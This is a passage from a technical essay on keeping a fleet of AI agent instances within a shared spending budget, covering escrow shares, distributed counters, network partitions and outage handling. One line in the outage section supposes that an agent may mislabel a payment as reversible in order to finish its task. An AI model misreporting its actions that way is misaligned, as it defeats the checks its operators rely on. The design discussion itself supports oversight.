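2. When the coordinator has received *k* signals, it has recorded half of the budget that was left at the start of the round. It then announces the next round.
3. The machines halve the amount per signal and continue, keeping any spending that they haven't yet reported.

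For the $10,000 budget, the rounds are:

| Round | Spending per signal | Recorded at the end | Unreported spending is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500.00 | $5,000.00 | $5,000.00 |
| 2 | $250.00 | $7,500.00 | $2,500.00 |
| 3 | $125.00 | $8,750.00 | $1,250.00 |
| 4 | $62.50 | $9,375.00 | $625.00 |
| 5 | $31.25 | $9,687.50 | $312.50 |
| 6 | $15.63 | $9,843.75 | $156.25 |
| 7 | $7.81 | $9,921.88 | $78.13 |

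The warning can't come late because each machine always has less than one signal's worth of unreported spending. At the end of round 3, the coordinator has recorded $8,750 and the ten machines together have less than 10 × $125 = $1,250 unreported, so the true total is below $10,000. The same reasoning holds in every round. If the coordinator raises the alarm after round 7, the fleet has spent between $9,921.88 and $10,000.

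Each round takes ten signals and ten announcements, which makes 140 messages for seven rounds. Checking every call centrally would take about 33,000 checks at $0.30 a call. In general, the method needs about

*k* × log₂(1/ε)

signals and as many announcements. Halving the error adds only one round, or 20 messages here. With a fixed sync interval, halving the error means halving the interval and sending twice as many reports all day.

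Cormode and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can do much better when ε is small. They give a randomised method whose message count doesn't depend on the number of machines, but the count grows with 1/ε² and the method has a small chance of failure. For an error of 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000, so the randomised method would send fewer messages only with thousands of machines.

The idea is easy to apply, but Cormode noted in *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012) that the theory had advanced further than its use in real systems. Unkey's rule that a region publishes nothing until usage reaches half the limit is a cruder version of the idea, because the region then goes back to publishing at a fixed interval.

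The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly. Suppose 200 looping instances spend $2,800 a second, and the last signal and the order to stop must each cross the Atlantic. The two trips take at least 65 milliseconds, and the fleet spends about $180 in that time. With reports every five seconds, the overshoot formula gives $12,600 for the same ten machines. The method also suits small model calls better than large purchases, because one $400 payment near the end could skip several rounds and pass the limit before any signal arrives.

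A company can combine this method with an exact counter to get a hard limit on model calls. The company sets the threshold at $9,500 instead of $10,000, which leaves $500 to cover spending while messages are in transit. When the alarm comes, every machine stops approving calls from its own count and sends the coordinator its final total. The gateway then checks each remaining call against the exact counter. At most about $574 is left by then, enough for 1,900 calls at $0.30. The whole day therefore takes about 2,100 messages and checks instead of 33,000.

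This arrangement stays within the limit only if the order to stop arrives in time. A machine that doesn't receive it keeps approving calls based on its own count, and at $2,800 a second the fleet uses up the $500 margin in less than 0.2 seconds. Each machine needs a fixed share of the budget that it can't exceed without permission, so that the limit holds even if the order arrives late.

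## Dividing the budget in advance

A machine that can spend only its own share can't push the fleet over the limit, however old its information about the other machines is. Suppose a coordinator, the service that holds the fleet's budget, starts the day with $10,000. It gives each of the 200 instances a share of $20 and deducts each share from its own pool before the instance can spend it, which leaves $6,000 in the pool. An instance's payments then come out of its own $20, without a check against the fleet's total, and the instance requests another share when it runs low. At every moment,

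pool + unspent shares + money spent = $10,000,

so the fleet can't spend more than $10,000.

A reservation sets money aside for one action, while a share sets it aside for actions the holder hasn't chosen yet. The gateway should keep each share's balance, because an agent that could edit its own balance could raise it. Each share still needs an atomic test and update, but this runs on one machine and delays only one instance.

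Shares don't slow down a runaway fleet. If all 200 instances looped at the pace of the agent in the Mandiant case, they would request about 140 new shares a second, though they would still stop at $10,000.

### Escrow and movable limits

The idea comes from O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), which deals with long database transactions, for example ones that pause for a person to answer a question. If such a transaction locked a number that many others need, such as a warehouse's stock, the others would have to wait. O'Neil's database sets aside only the quantity that the transaction requests and lets others use the rest. A transaction may request more than it uses, which O'Neil compares to an advance on travel expenses. If the transaction succeeds, the unused part goes back, and if it fails, the whole amount does.

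To decide whether to accept a request, the database tracks the lowest and highest values the stock could end at. In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100 units and one transaction sets aside 50, so the lowest possible value is 50 and the highest is 100. A second transaction asks for another 50 on the condition that at least 20 remain. The database rejects this request because the lowest value would drop to 0. It accepts a request for 20 on the condition that 30 remain, because the lowest value would then be exactly 30. Testing the lowest value ensures that the database can fulfill every request it has accepted, whichever transactions later fail.

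O'Neil's method worked inside one database. In *The Demarcation Protocol*, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) applied a related idea to separate sites. In their example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base gets its own minimum. If both minimums are 50, each base can send away 30 aircraft without asking the other.

The bases can move their lines, as long as one base raises its line before the other lowers its own. Suppose base A can spare five of its 30. It first raises its line to 55 and then tells base B, which lowers its line to 45. If the message gets lost, the lines add up to 105, so five aircraft that could have left have to stay, but the minimum still holds. If B had lowered its line first, the lines would have added up to 95 until A raised its own, and the bases together could have sent away too many aircraft. With money, the giver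 likewise has to deduct an amount before the receiver adds it.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina calculated, but did not measure, how the demarcation protocol would compare on two computers with two-phase commit, in which both sites lock their data and agree on every transaction. With short transactions that never needed a change of limits, the demarcation protocol could handle 563 transactions a second and two-phase commit 308. When every transaction hit a conflict, the demarcation protocol needed 228 milliseconds to change a limit and run the transaction again, while two-phase commit needed 340 milliseconds because it had to wait for a lock at the other site.

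The protocol's messages give only the amount by which a line moves. They can arrive in any order, but a message that arrived twice would move the line twice.

### The Bounded Counter

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a counter that also copes with repeated messages. Each site has a copy of a table *R* and a list *U*:

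- *R*[*i*][*i*] is the budget that site *i* has added.
- *R*[*i*][*j*] is the amount that site *i* has given to site *j*.
- *U*[*i*] is the amount that site *i* has spent.

Site *i* can still spend what it added and received, minus what it gave away and spent:

*R*[*i*][*i*] + Σ *R*[*j*][*i*] − Σ *R*[*i*][*j*] − *U*[*i*],

where both sums run over all other sites *j*.

Take a $10,000 budget that starts in Virginia. Virginia has given $3,000 each to Frankfurt and Singapore, and all three sites have spent some money:

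| Giver | To Virginia | To Frankfurt | To Singapore | Spent by the giver | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Frankfurt | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,800 | $200 |
| Singapore | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 | $2,400 |

The three remainders add up to $4,100, which is $10,000 minus the $5,900 spent. The counter then works with three operations:

1. **Spend.** A site compares the payment with its own remainder and adds it to its entry in *U*. It doesn't contact anyone.
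2. **Transfer.** Frankfurt is running low, so it asks the site that seems to have the most for half of the difference, ($2,400 − $200) / 2 = $1,100. Singapore checks that it can spare the money and adds $1,100 to its "To Frankfurt" entry. Both sites now have $1,300.
3. **Merge.** Sites send each other their tables from time to time. For each entry, the receiver keeps the larger of the two values, as in Unkey's counters, so repeated or late tables do no harm.

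Only Singapore changes Singapore's row, so its own record of what it has spent or given away is always complete. If Frankfurt hasn't yet received the update about the $1,100, its copy shows less money than it really has. Repeated requests are also harmless. Frankfurt's request includes the total that its copy shows it has received from Singapore, and Singapore ignores the request if its own record shows a larger total.

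Merging keeps the larger value, so *U* can't go down and a site has to record a refund as new budget. If a site reserved $0.30 for a model call that cost $0.13, it adds $0.17 to its own entry in *R*.

The full table has one row and one column per holder, so 200 instances would need 40,000 entries in every copy. Balegas and colleagues describe a smaller version in which each holder stores about four numbers per holder, or 800 for 200 instances. However, they designed the counter for a few data centers and treat each data center as a single holder. With that design, all the instances in a region would draw on one regional share through one local counter.

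The researchers tested the counter with the Riak database in Amazon data centers in the eastern US, the western US and Europe. For comparison, they kept a strongly consistent counter in the eastern US, which clients elsewhere reached over a round trip of 80 to 96 milliseconds. With the Bounded Counter, every client used its local data center, and the faster of two versions took only about 2 milliseconds longer than Riak's uncoordinated counters. The uncoordinated counters allowed overspending, which grew with the number of clients.

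Under heavy load, half of all operations on the strongly consistent counter failed with 100 clients, and 90% failed with 200. This result is limited evidence about central counters in general, because Riak rejects a write if another client has changed the value since the read. A single conditional update avoids such failures but still requires a round trip.

In another test, five clients did nothing but spend from a budget of 6,000 units until it ran out. Most operations stayed fast because sites that ran low requested more budget in the background. A few were slow because a site had to fetch budget before it could respond, and this happened more often near the end. Once the budget was gone, sites refused operations quickly because they don't request budget from other sites that appear to have none left.

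*Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same counter with a national health budget. Each pharmacy and hospital gets a share in advance, and one pharmacy can donate part of its share to another before the other needs it. A purchase must wait for other sites only if it exceeds the local share.

### Fixed splits and refills

Fixed shares are simpler, and Amazon's DynamoDB database originally used them. Customers bought a certain number of writes a second for a table, and DynamoDB divided that number equally among the table's partitions. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table with 3,200 writes a second and four partitions, which get 800 each. If one partition received 1,000 writes a second and the others almost none, DynamoDB would reject 200 of them, even though the customer had paid for 3,200. Customers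 responded by buying capacity that they didn't use.

A fixed split also causes delays if the gateway makes actions wait instead of refusing them. *When Two is Worse Than One* (Guérin, 2019) compares one token bucket with several smaller ones that have the same total capacity and refill rate. A token here is a permission to act, not a piece of text. Suppose the fleet may send ten emails at once and then one every six seconds. If ten emails arrive together, they all leave immediately. If the company splits the bucket evenly between Virginia and Frankfurt, each site may send five at once and then one every 12 seconds. If all ten emails then arrive in Frankfurt, five leave immediately and the others wait 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 seconds. The ten emails wait 18 seconds on average, while Virginia's five permissions go unused.

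Guérin's abstract states that splitting always increases the average delay. The theorem proves only that splitting never reduces it, whatever the pattern of arrivals and however the jobs are distributed. For example, if five emails had arrived at each site, none would have waited under either arrangement. Splitting can't reduce the delay because a single bucket uses its full refill rate whenever jobs are waiting, while a split system wastes part of the rate when one bucket is full and another has a queue. The single bucket therefore never has more jobs waiting than the split system, so its total waiting time can't be longer. The theorem doesn't cover buckets that pass tokens to each other.

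DynamoDB first added ways to lend unused capacity to busy partitions. One of them removed over 99.99% of the rejections caused by uneven traffic, but it reacted only after DynamoDB had begun to reject requests. Amazon then replaced it with a refill scheme called global admission control. Each machine that receives requests, called a request router, keeps a supply of tokens for a table and deducts some for every request. When the tokens run out or expire, the router gets more from a central service, which estimates the table's total consumption and hands out tokens for the next period. Routers contact this service every few seconds rather than for each request, which matters in a database that handled up to 89.2 million requests a second from Amazon's own systems during a sale in 2021.

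These tokens resemble shares, but they are probably not exclusive. The central service works from an estimate and keeps only temporary state, which it calculates from the routers' requests. Amazon can restart any of the service's servers without interrupting the database, but a restarted server may not know which tokens are still in use, so it could hand out the same capacity again. DynamoDB can tolerate this because the tokens expire quickly and each partition has its own cap. A coordinator for a daily budget would have to save every share to disk before handing it out.

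### How large a share should be

Larger shares need fewer refills but leave more money with instances that aren't using it. With *N* holders, a limit of *L* and shares of size *q*,

most that can be stranded ≈ *N* × *q*, and refills to use the whole budget = *L* / *q*.

For the $10,000 limit and 200 instances:

| Share | Most that can be stranded | Refills, including the first shares |
|---|---|---|
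| $50 | $10,000 | 200 |
| $20 | $4,000 | 500 |
| $5 | $1,000 | 2,000 |
| $1 | $200 | 10,000 |

The stranded budget multiplied by the number of refills is always *N* × *L*, so halving the stranded budget doubles the number of refills. The stranded amounts are worst cases, in which one instance requests money when the pool is empty and all the others have full shares. If the shares were half used on average, $20 shares would strand about $2,000.

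For model calls at $0.30, $5 shares are a better choice than $20 shares. The $5 shares need 2,000 refills a day, or one every 43 seconds, while checking every call centrally takes about 33,000 checks a day. Refills at that rate add little load, so there is little reason to use $20 shares, which strand four times as much of the budget.

Having fewer holders helps even more. If the company gives $20 shares to ten gateway machines instead of 200 instances, the shares can strand only $200 and still need only 500 refills. All instances that use the same gateway machine then draw on one share. A busy instance can use up that share, so the company may also want a cap on each instance.

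A share also has to cover the most expensive single action. In one of the *Token Budgets* tests, shares that were too small blocked every call. If 200 instances hold $20 each, none can make a $25 purchase from its share, even though together they hold $4,000. An instance can request the exact amount from the pool, which works until the pool runs low. For $400 purchases, dividing the budget has little benefit, because 25 purchases use up the day's budget and the gateway can easily check each one centrally.

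The coordinator can also hand out smaller shares as the pool shrinks. With $20 shares for the first $8,000 and $2 shares after that, spending the day's budget takes 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 refills. But an instance that took $20 in the morning and then went idle still has it in the evening.

### Unused shares and dead instances

An instance should return its unspent money when it finishes. Suppose each instance runs for an hour before a new one replaces it. If each new instance takes $20 and returns nothing, the pool is empty after 500 instances, or two and a half hours, even if no instance has spent anything.

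When an instance returns money to the coordinator, it has to deduct the amount before the coordinator adds it, as in any other transfer. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each transfer its own identifier and a single record that can change from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled", but never both. The sender can therefore safely repeat an unanswered message, and the amount stays in transit until the record shows a decision.

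Expiry recovers money from instances that stay alive but idle. If a share lapses after an hour, the coordinator can return its money to the pool without hearing from the instance. The coordinator should wait slightly longer than the instance before treating a share as expired, in case their clocks disagree. Very short terms defeat the purpose of shares. If 200 instances renewed their shares every minute, they would send 288,000 requests a day, far more than a central check of every model call would need. Hourly renewal would require 4,800.

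Shares of a daily budget also have to expire at midnight. If Monday's $20 shares stayed valid, the fleet could spend up to $4,000 of Monday's money on Tuesday in addition to Tuesday's $10,000.

An instance that dies can't report how it used its share. Suppose it received $20, spent $7, sent a $3 payment that was never confirmed, and left $10 untouched. This money isn't safe to reuse just because the share has expired, for the same reason that a timeout doesn't justify a refund. Zhu and Wang give each share a generation number. To reclaim the share, the controller raises the number and has every gateway refuse new actions under the old one.

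The controller then has to account for everything the instance had already sent. It can reissue the untouched $10 under the new number only after the $3 payment has a confirmed outcome or an administrator has written it off. One unconfirmed payment can therefore tie up the rest of a share, which is another reason to keep shares small.

A crashed agent causes much less trouble if its gateway machine holds the agent's share of the budget, because the gateway still has a record of what it sent and how much of the share remains. The same problem arises if the gateway fails, but a company has far fewer gateways than agents and can save their balances to disk.

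### Shares for subagents

An instance that starts subagents can divide its share among them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each worker a subcontract with its own limits, and the combined limits must fit within the parent's. The software checks consumption between actions, so a single call can still exceed a worker's limit before the software measures it, as Zhu and Wang point out. Reserving part of the worker's share before each call prevents this.

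*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also includes the parent's own spending in the rule:

parent's own cost + sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget.

Suppose an instance with $20 keeps $4 and gives four subagents $4 each. One of them starts two helpers with $1.50 each and keeps $1. That subagent and its helpers can spend at most $4 together, so the whole tree can spend at most $20. The paper's proof applies this argument at every level. The limit still holds when agents retry, because retries draw on the same budget.

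If the whole plan is known in advance, a program can check the rule in one pass before the first model call. An agent that decides halfway through to start another subagent has to split its budget again, and it can allocate only what remains.

When a parent agent gives a child part of its budget, the system has to deduct that amount from the parent's own budget. Otherwise, the parent can promise the same $4 to every child. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, makes this deduction and doesn't let a child have unlimited use of anything that is limited for the parent. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $20 could "give" a child −$5 and end up with $25. Version 0.0.4 fixed this, and any software that splits budgets should test that it rejects negative amounts.

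Each level of splitting can leave more money with agents that don't need it. If one of the four subagents needs $6, it has to stop at $4 even when the other three haven't spent any of their combined $12. It can request more from the parent, but the parent may first have to take money back from the other three.

Branches can also merge, for example when a reviewer combines the work of subagents A and B. Suppose A and B each report a balance of $6, but both are counting the same $6, which they had given to a specialist working for both of them. If the reviewer adds the two balances, it gets a total of $12 and can spend $6 that nobody issued.

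Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating a budget as a set of numbered units. A program can store ranges instead of listing every cent. If A and B both refer to cents 1 to 600, their ranges overlap and the protocol rejects the join. If B's range is 601 to 1,200, the reviewer can receive a combined share of $12. One atomic step then closes the two old shares and opens the new one, so A and B can't keep spending. Money that belongs to an action still in progress can't be moved.

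The reviewer often doesn't need to combine the two shares. It can use B's results without taking over B's share, or keep the shares separate and charge each new action to one of them.

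## When the counter cannot be reached

A gateway that holds a share of the budget can keep approving payments when the network fails, because it doesn't have to ask anyone. A gateway that depends on a central counter has to choose what to do. Suppose again that the fleet has spent $6,000 of its $10,000 daily budget when the link between Virginia and Frankfurt breaks. The counter is in Virginia, so the Virginia gateway carries on as usual. The Frankfurt gateway has these options:

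| What the Frankfurt gateway does | Most it can spend | Most the fleet can spend that day |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every payment | $0 | $10,000 |
| Approves payments against the last total it received | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Approves every payment | No limit | No limit |
| Spends only a $1,500 share that it already holds | $1,500 | $10,000 |

A gateway that cannot reach the counter fails closed if it refuses requests and fails open if it approves them. Failing open against the last known total still limits the overspend. If *m* groups of machines lose contact with each other while *r* dollars remain, and each group spends all of it, the overshoot is (*m* − 1) × *r*. With $4,000 remaining, the overshoot is $4,000 for two sites and $36,000 for ten gateway machines that all lose contact with each other.

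### Why no other option keeps the limit

A cleverer rule can't let both sites use the unassigned money safely. Zhu and Wang prove this with a single unit of budget that belongs to neither site when the link breaks. They compare three situations:

1. Only Frankfurt receives a request. If the unit is to be usable there, Frankfurt has to approve.
2. Only Virginia receives a request. For the same reason, Virginia has to approve.
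3. Both receive a request. Frankfurt has exactly the same information as in the first situation, so it approves. Virginia has the same information as in the second, so it approves too, and the fleet spends the unit twice.

The proof already assumes that no machine crashes and no disk loses data, so more reliable hardware doesn't help. Random choices don't help either, because if each site approves with a probability of one half, both approve a quarter of the time. A rule such as "Frankfurt always gets the last unit" works only because it assigns the unit before the link breaks, which is the same as giving Frankfurt a share.

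Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a patient who exploits the gap. He has a prescription for one box of aspirin, and he and an accomplice present it at the same time in two Danish towns whose databases haven't yet exchanged updates. Each pharmacy hands over a box. An agent could do the same without bad intent if its software responds to a slow payment by sending it again through another gateway.

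Many databases keep three copies of a counter and accept an update once two of them have stored it. If the network splits, the side with two copies can continue. This helps when the failed site would otherwise have held the only counter. The other side still has to refuse requests or rely on a share of the budget.

Dividing the budget into shares keeps total spending within the limit however long the partition lasts. Zhu and Wang prove that each side can spend at most what it held when the link broke, as long as neither side accepts a transfer from the other during the partition. Money in transit when the link broke usually can't be spent until the link works again.

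### CAP and PACELC

This argument is closely related to the CAP theorem, a result about data that several machines share. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, traces the idea to the computer scientist Eric Brewer in 2000. According to *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems* (2024), a designer can give up availability to keep strong consistency, or the reverse. This reading is narrower than the common summary, which is that a designer can freely choose any two of the three properties.

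The proof of CAP also isolates two groups of machines. *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (2025) explains that one group stores a new value, and the other then answers a read without it. The theorem therefore concerns reads that must return the latest value. A spending limit can be enforced without such reads. With its $1,500 share, Frankfurt has no access to the fleet's current total, but it can't break the limit. Shares don't contradict the theorem, because they don't provide that total.

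Some operations don't need the total. Shapiro and colleagues point out that a bank can accept deposits without synchronising its branches, and that withdrawals require synchronisation only when the balance is low. Similarly, a gateway can always record a supplier's refund during an outage.

CAP applies only during a partition, which is rare. Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, proposed a longer acronym, PACELC, which DBMS2's *Daniel Abadi on NoSQL design tradeoffs* (2010) quotes. If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C). Else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). Abadi's example is Dynamo, an Amazon data store that gives up consistency in both cases. The same two questions sort the designs for a fleet-wide limit:

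| Design | During a partition | On a healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| Central counter that fails closed | Keeps the limit but refuses work | Exact, with a wait for each check |
| Central counter that fails open | Keeps working but may exceed the limit | Exact, with a wait for each check |
| Local counts, exchanged at intervals | Keeps working but may exceed the limit | Fast, with some overshoot |
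| Shares | Keeps the limit and works until the share runs out | Fast and within the limit, with some stranded budget |

The right-hand column determines the delay on an ordinary day. A Frankfurt gateway that uses the counter in Virginia waits at least 65 milliseconds for every check, even if the link never fails.

The two halves of PACELC also overlap. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats a partition as the extreme case of latency, in which a message never arrives. A gateway can't distinguish a slow answer from a lost one, so in practice its timeout determines when an outage begins. If the Frankfurt gateway waits only 100 milliseconds, a slightly congested link will count as an outage, perhaps many times a day. If the gateway fails open, spending goes unchecked each time. Model calls usually take seconds, so a timeout of one or two seconds would add relatively little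 delay and avoid most false alarms.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

A limit check can also fail while the network is working. On June 12, 2025, a fault in a quota check disrupted much of Google Cloud. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks requests to Google's programming interfaces for authorisation, policy and quota. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own database, and Google copies changes in the rules to every region almost instantly. The outage developed as follows:

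1. On May 29, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and installed them region by region. No existing policy used the new code, so nobody discovered that it crashed on an empty field.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. It reached all regions within seconds, and Service Control began to crash repeatedly everywhere.
3. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a switch to turn off the faulty check ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it within 40.
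4. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database table and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, lists more than 70 affected cloud products and ten office applications, including Gmail and Google Drive. Machines that customers had already rented kept running. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) adds that the outage affected Spotify and some Cloudflare services. Ventrata had trouble with web orders and payments. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled its status page, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud.

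During the outage, engineers restored service by bypassing the faulty quota check, in effect failing open by hand. Google later promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still go through when a check breaks. It also said it would roll out global changes gradually, keep new code off by default and make restarting programs wait for random intervals.

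A company with a fleet of agents could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Regional counters protect it from a broken link, but not from a faulty rule that reaches every region at once, so it should try a new rule on one gateway machine first. An emergency order to stop spending has to reach every machine immediately, so the company should test its delivery path in advance instead. The alarm for a failed gateway should run on separate infrastructure.

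### What an unmetered hour could cost

For Google, failing open on quotas is reasonable. A quota mainly stops customers from using too much capacity, and a few hours without it would probably have done less harm than refusing requests around the world. (Failing open on authorisation would be far more dangerous, because it would admit people with no right to the data.) A fleet's spending limit protects something different. If the gateway approved everything for an hour, the cost would depend on what the 200 instances were doing:

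| Activity during the hour | Spending |
|---|---|
| The $10,000 daily budget, spread evenly | $417 |
| Each instance starts a $0.30 model call every five seconds | $43,200 |
| Each instance loops like the agent in the Mandiant case | About $10 million |

A $500 cap on each instance would reduce the last figure to $100,000, if the gateway machines can enforce it from their own records. Such caps are too loose to enforce the fleet-wide limit, but they keep working when the shared counter doesn't. If 200 instances each sent one email a second, they would send 720,000 in the hour, which is 144 days' allowance.

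If the gateway fails closed instead, a one-hour outage delays an average of $417 of spending, and the fleet can make most of those purchases later. The damage is greater if customers are waiting, because a support fleet that can't call its model can't answer anyone. Google had an outage of this kind on February 27, 2026, when a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models use. The filter in effect failed closed, and Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers had increased error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes.

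Even if the counter works 99.9% of the time, leaving under nine hours of outage a year, and runaway fleets are rarer still, the two events aren't independent, because a runaway fleet could itself overload the counter. If all 200 instances looped at the Mandiant pace, reserving and settling their calls would take about 1,660 updates a second, more than the 1,000 that a single DynamoDB item can handle. A gateway that fails open would then stop enforcing the limit just when the company needs it. An attacker could also disable the counter on purpose.

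Whichever way the gateway fails, it should return an error that identifies the cause. In the February outage, some Gemini customers mostly received the error code for exhausted resources, although the fault was in the filter. An agent that mistakes an outage for an empty budget may abandon its task when it only needs to wait. Zhu and Wang's protocol uses separate codes for a share that has run out and for an action whose outcome is unknown.

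### Designs between open and closed

The company doesn't have to make the same choice for every action. The gateway can sort actions by how much harm one extra action would do and how much a delay would cost:

| Action | During an outage |
|---|---|
| Rereading a customer record that the fleet has already counted today | Allow |
| Calling a model to answer a waiting customer | Allow within a small allowance |
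| Paying a supplier | Pay from a share, or queue |
| Sending an external email | Queue |
| Exporting new customer records | Refuse |

The simplest version refuses only irreversible actions, but reversible actions can still cause problems in large numbers. For example, 5,000 refundable hotel bookings tie up a great deal of money, and some hotels will charge a cancellation fee. The gateway should also classify the actions itself, because an agent trying to finish its task may describe a payment as reversible when it isn't.

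A small offline allowance lets urgent work continue. If each of *N* instances may spend *a* dollars while the counter is unreachable, the overshoot is at most *N* × *a*. For 200 instances with $10 each, that is $2,000. The company can prevent this overshoot by stopping ordinary spending at $8,000 and reserving each instance's $10 share for outages. On a day without an outage, the reserved $2,000 goes unused.

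The allowance has to cover the whole day. If it reset with each outage, ten outages in a day would allow $20,000 of spending. Instances that start during an outage shouldn't get a new allowance either.

Queueing suits actions that can wait. An invoice can usually go out an hour late, but a bid in an auction can't. Guan cites similar advice about rate limits from engineers at the payments company Stripe, who say the limits work best where users can change the pace of their requests without affecting the outcome. An instance that waits for an answer adds only one request to the queue, but one that moves on to its next task can add thousands, so the queue needs a maximum length and each request needs an expiry time. When the counter returns, the gateway has to check prices, stock and permissions again, because they may have changed.

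If both sites kept spending, they have to reconcile their records afterwards by adding up what each one spent since the link broke. Comparing balances isn't enough, because the balances can match and both be wrong. Suppose both sites started from a total of $6,000 and each spent another $3,000. Both counters read $9,000, but the fleet has spent $12,000. Adding up the separate spending reveals the $2,000 overshoot but doesn't undo it, so reconciliation works best when the company can recover or absorb the loss.

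### Cash machines and payment cards

Banks have long accepted small losses of this kind. A cash machine that can't reach the bank may still pay out small amounts, such as the $200 used as an example in course notes from SFU Innovation. If the customer overdraws the account, the bank adds a charge later. High Scalability's *Myth*, a blog post about Brewer's view of banking systems, describes the withdrawal limit as a way to bound the risk and treats an occasional loss as a cost of business.

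A limit at each machine doesn't bound the total, though. A customer who visited ten disconnected machines could withdraw $2,000. Chip cards address this by keeping a counter on the card, which goes wherever the customer goes. Under EMV, the common standard for chip cards, the bank can store limits on the number or total value of purchases that the card makes without contacting the bank. A typical arrangement has a lower and an upper limit:

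1. When a customer pays, the chip adds the purchase to its record of offline spending.
2. If the new total is above the lower limit, the card asks the shop's terminal to contact the bank.
3. If the terminal can't reach the bank, the card can still approve the purchase up to the upper limit. Beyond that, it declines.
4. After the bank approves a purchase online, it can reset the counter.

Suppose the limits are $50 and $150 and the card has already approved $40 in purchases offline. A $30 purchase brings the total to $70, so the card first tries to go online but can approve the purchase if there is no connection. A further $90 purchase would bring the total to $160, so the card declines it unless the terminal reaches the bank.

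An agent gateway can use the same pair of limits. It requests a new share when its current one runs low, and keeps spending until the current one is used up. However, a card's offline limit isn't necessarily a share, because the bank may not have set the money aside in the customer's account. A bank with 1,000 such cards could have to cover $150,000 of offline purchases.

The card's counter also depends on hardware that is difficult to copy or reset. An agent instance is software, so an operator can copy it or restore it from a backup. If the instance kept its own allowance, each copy would have the full amount and each restored instance would get its old balance back. The gateway should therefore store the allowance, just as it stores the balance of a share.

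### Rebuilding a lost count

An outage can also destroy the count. If a counter restarts at zero in the afternoon, the fleet can spend the whole day's budget again. The gateway can rebuild the count if it saved each reservation before sending the action.

Zhu and Wang's recovery program checks every operation that has no final result. It returns the money reserved for actions that never became ready to send. For the others, it uses the action's key to look up the outcome on the receiving side, and keeps the money in quarantine until the outcome is known. If the log shows $6,200 of settled spending, $300 reserved for actions that never became ready and $500 for payments without an answer, the counter restarts at $6,700, which includes the $500 but not the $300.

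The fleet doesn't have to stop while this program runs. Suppose the last saved total is $6,000, from two minutes before the crash, and the gateways can approve up to 40 calls a second at $0.30 each. The fleet can have spent at most $1,440 more in those two minutes, so the counter can restart at $7,440 and come down when the program finishes.

Failover to a replica (a second copy of the counter) is faster but can lose recent updates. By default, Redis confirms an update without waiting for its replicas to receive it. If the main server fails while the replica is a second behind, the new count omits one second of spending, which is $12 at 40 model calls a second but about $2,800 if the whole fleet is looping. The gateway machines can restore the missing approvals if they keep a list of their latest ones, each with its identifier, and send it to the new server. When the server can't determine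 whether it has already counted an approval, it should add it, because an overcount only leaves some of the budget unspent.

The old server may also still be running, cut off from its replica but still connected to some gateway machines. Those machines would then approve payments against one count while the rest used another. Before the replica takes over, the system has to block the old server, for example by having every gateway reject approvals that carry an outdated generation number.

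Failover can also start late. After a power failure in one of Google's London data centers on October 20, 2026, some databases with a standby copy in another zone took up to 95 minutes to begin switching to it, according to Google Cloud. The gateway therefore needs a rule for outages even if its counter has a replica.

### Restarting a waiting fleet

Once the counter is back, the waiting instances can overload it again. A counter that handles 1,000 updates a second can easily serve 200 instances if each asks once. But if each one retries ten times a second, they send 2,000 requests a second, and the counter may never catch up. The restarting copies of Service Control caused a similar overload in Iowa, and Google's engineers had to slow the restarts so the database could recover.

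The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff. An instance waits a random time of up to one second after the first failure, up to two seconds after the second, up to four after the third, and so on up to a maximum. If the maximum is 60 seconds, instances that have reached it wait 30 seconds on average, so 200 of them send about seven requests a second. However, an instance may stay idle for up to a minute after the counter has recovered.

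The gateway can also control when instances resume. In London, Google's engineers returned traffic to the failed zone gradually, and only after checking the storage systems. A gateway could readmit 20 instances every ten seconds, bringing back all 200 in a minute and a half. If each instance makes one $0.30 call every five seconds, the first group spends only $1.20 a second, so an operator has some time to notice a wrong count before the whole fleet is spending against it.

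## When many copies act at once

Correlated actions are actions that many instances take at about the same time for a common reason, such as the rush of retries after an outage. The instances don't have to communicate for this to happen. Many events can trigger correlated actions in copies of one model with the same prompt. A scheduler may start all 200 instances at nine o'clock. A supplier may announce that prices will rise at midnight, and every purchasing instance that reads the notice may decide to buy today. A faulty update to the shared prompt can change the whole fleet's behaviour within a minute.

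A burst of simultaneous actions can push the fleet over its limit if the gateway counts locally, deducts from the budget only after each action, or allows actions when it can't check the budget. The gateway can prevent this by reserving every amount on an exact counter or by handing out shares of the budget.

### The same average with larger bursts

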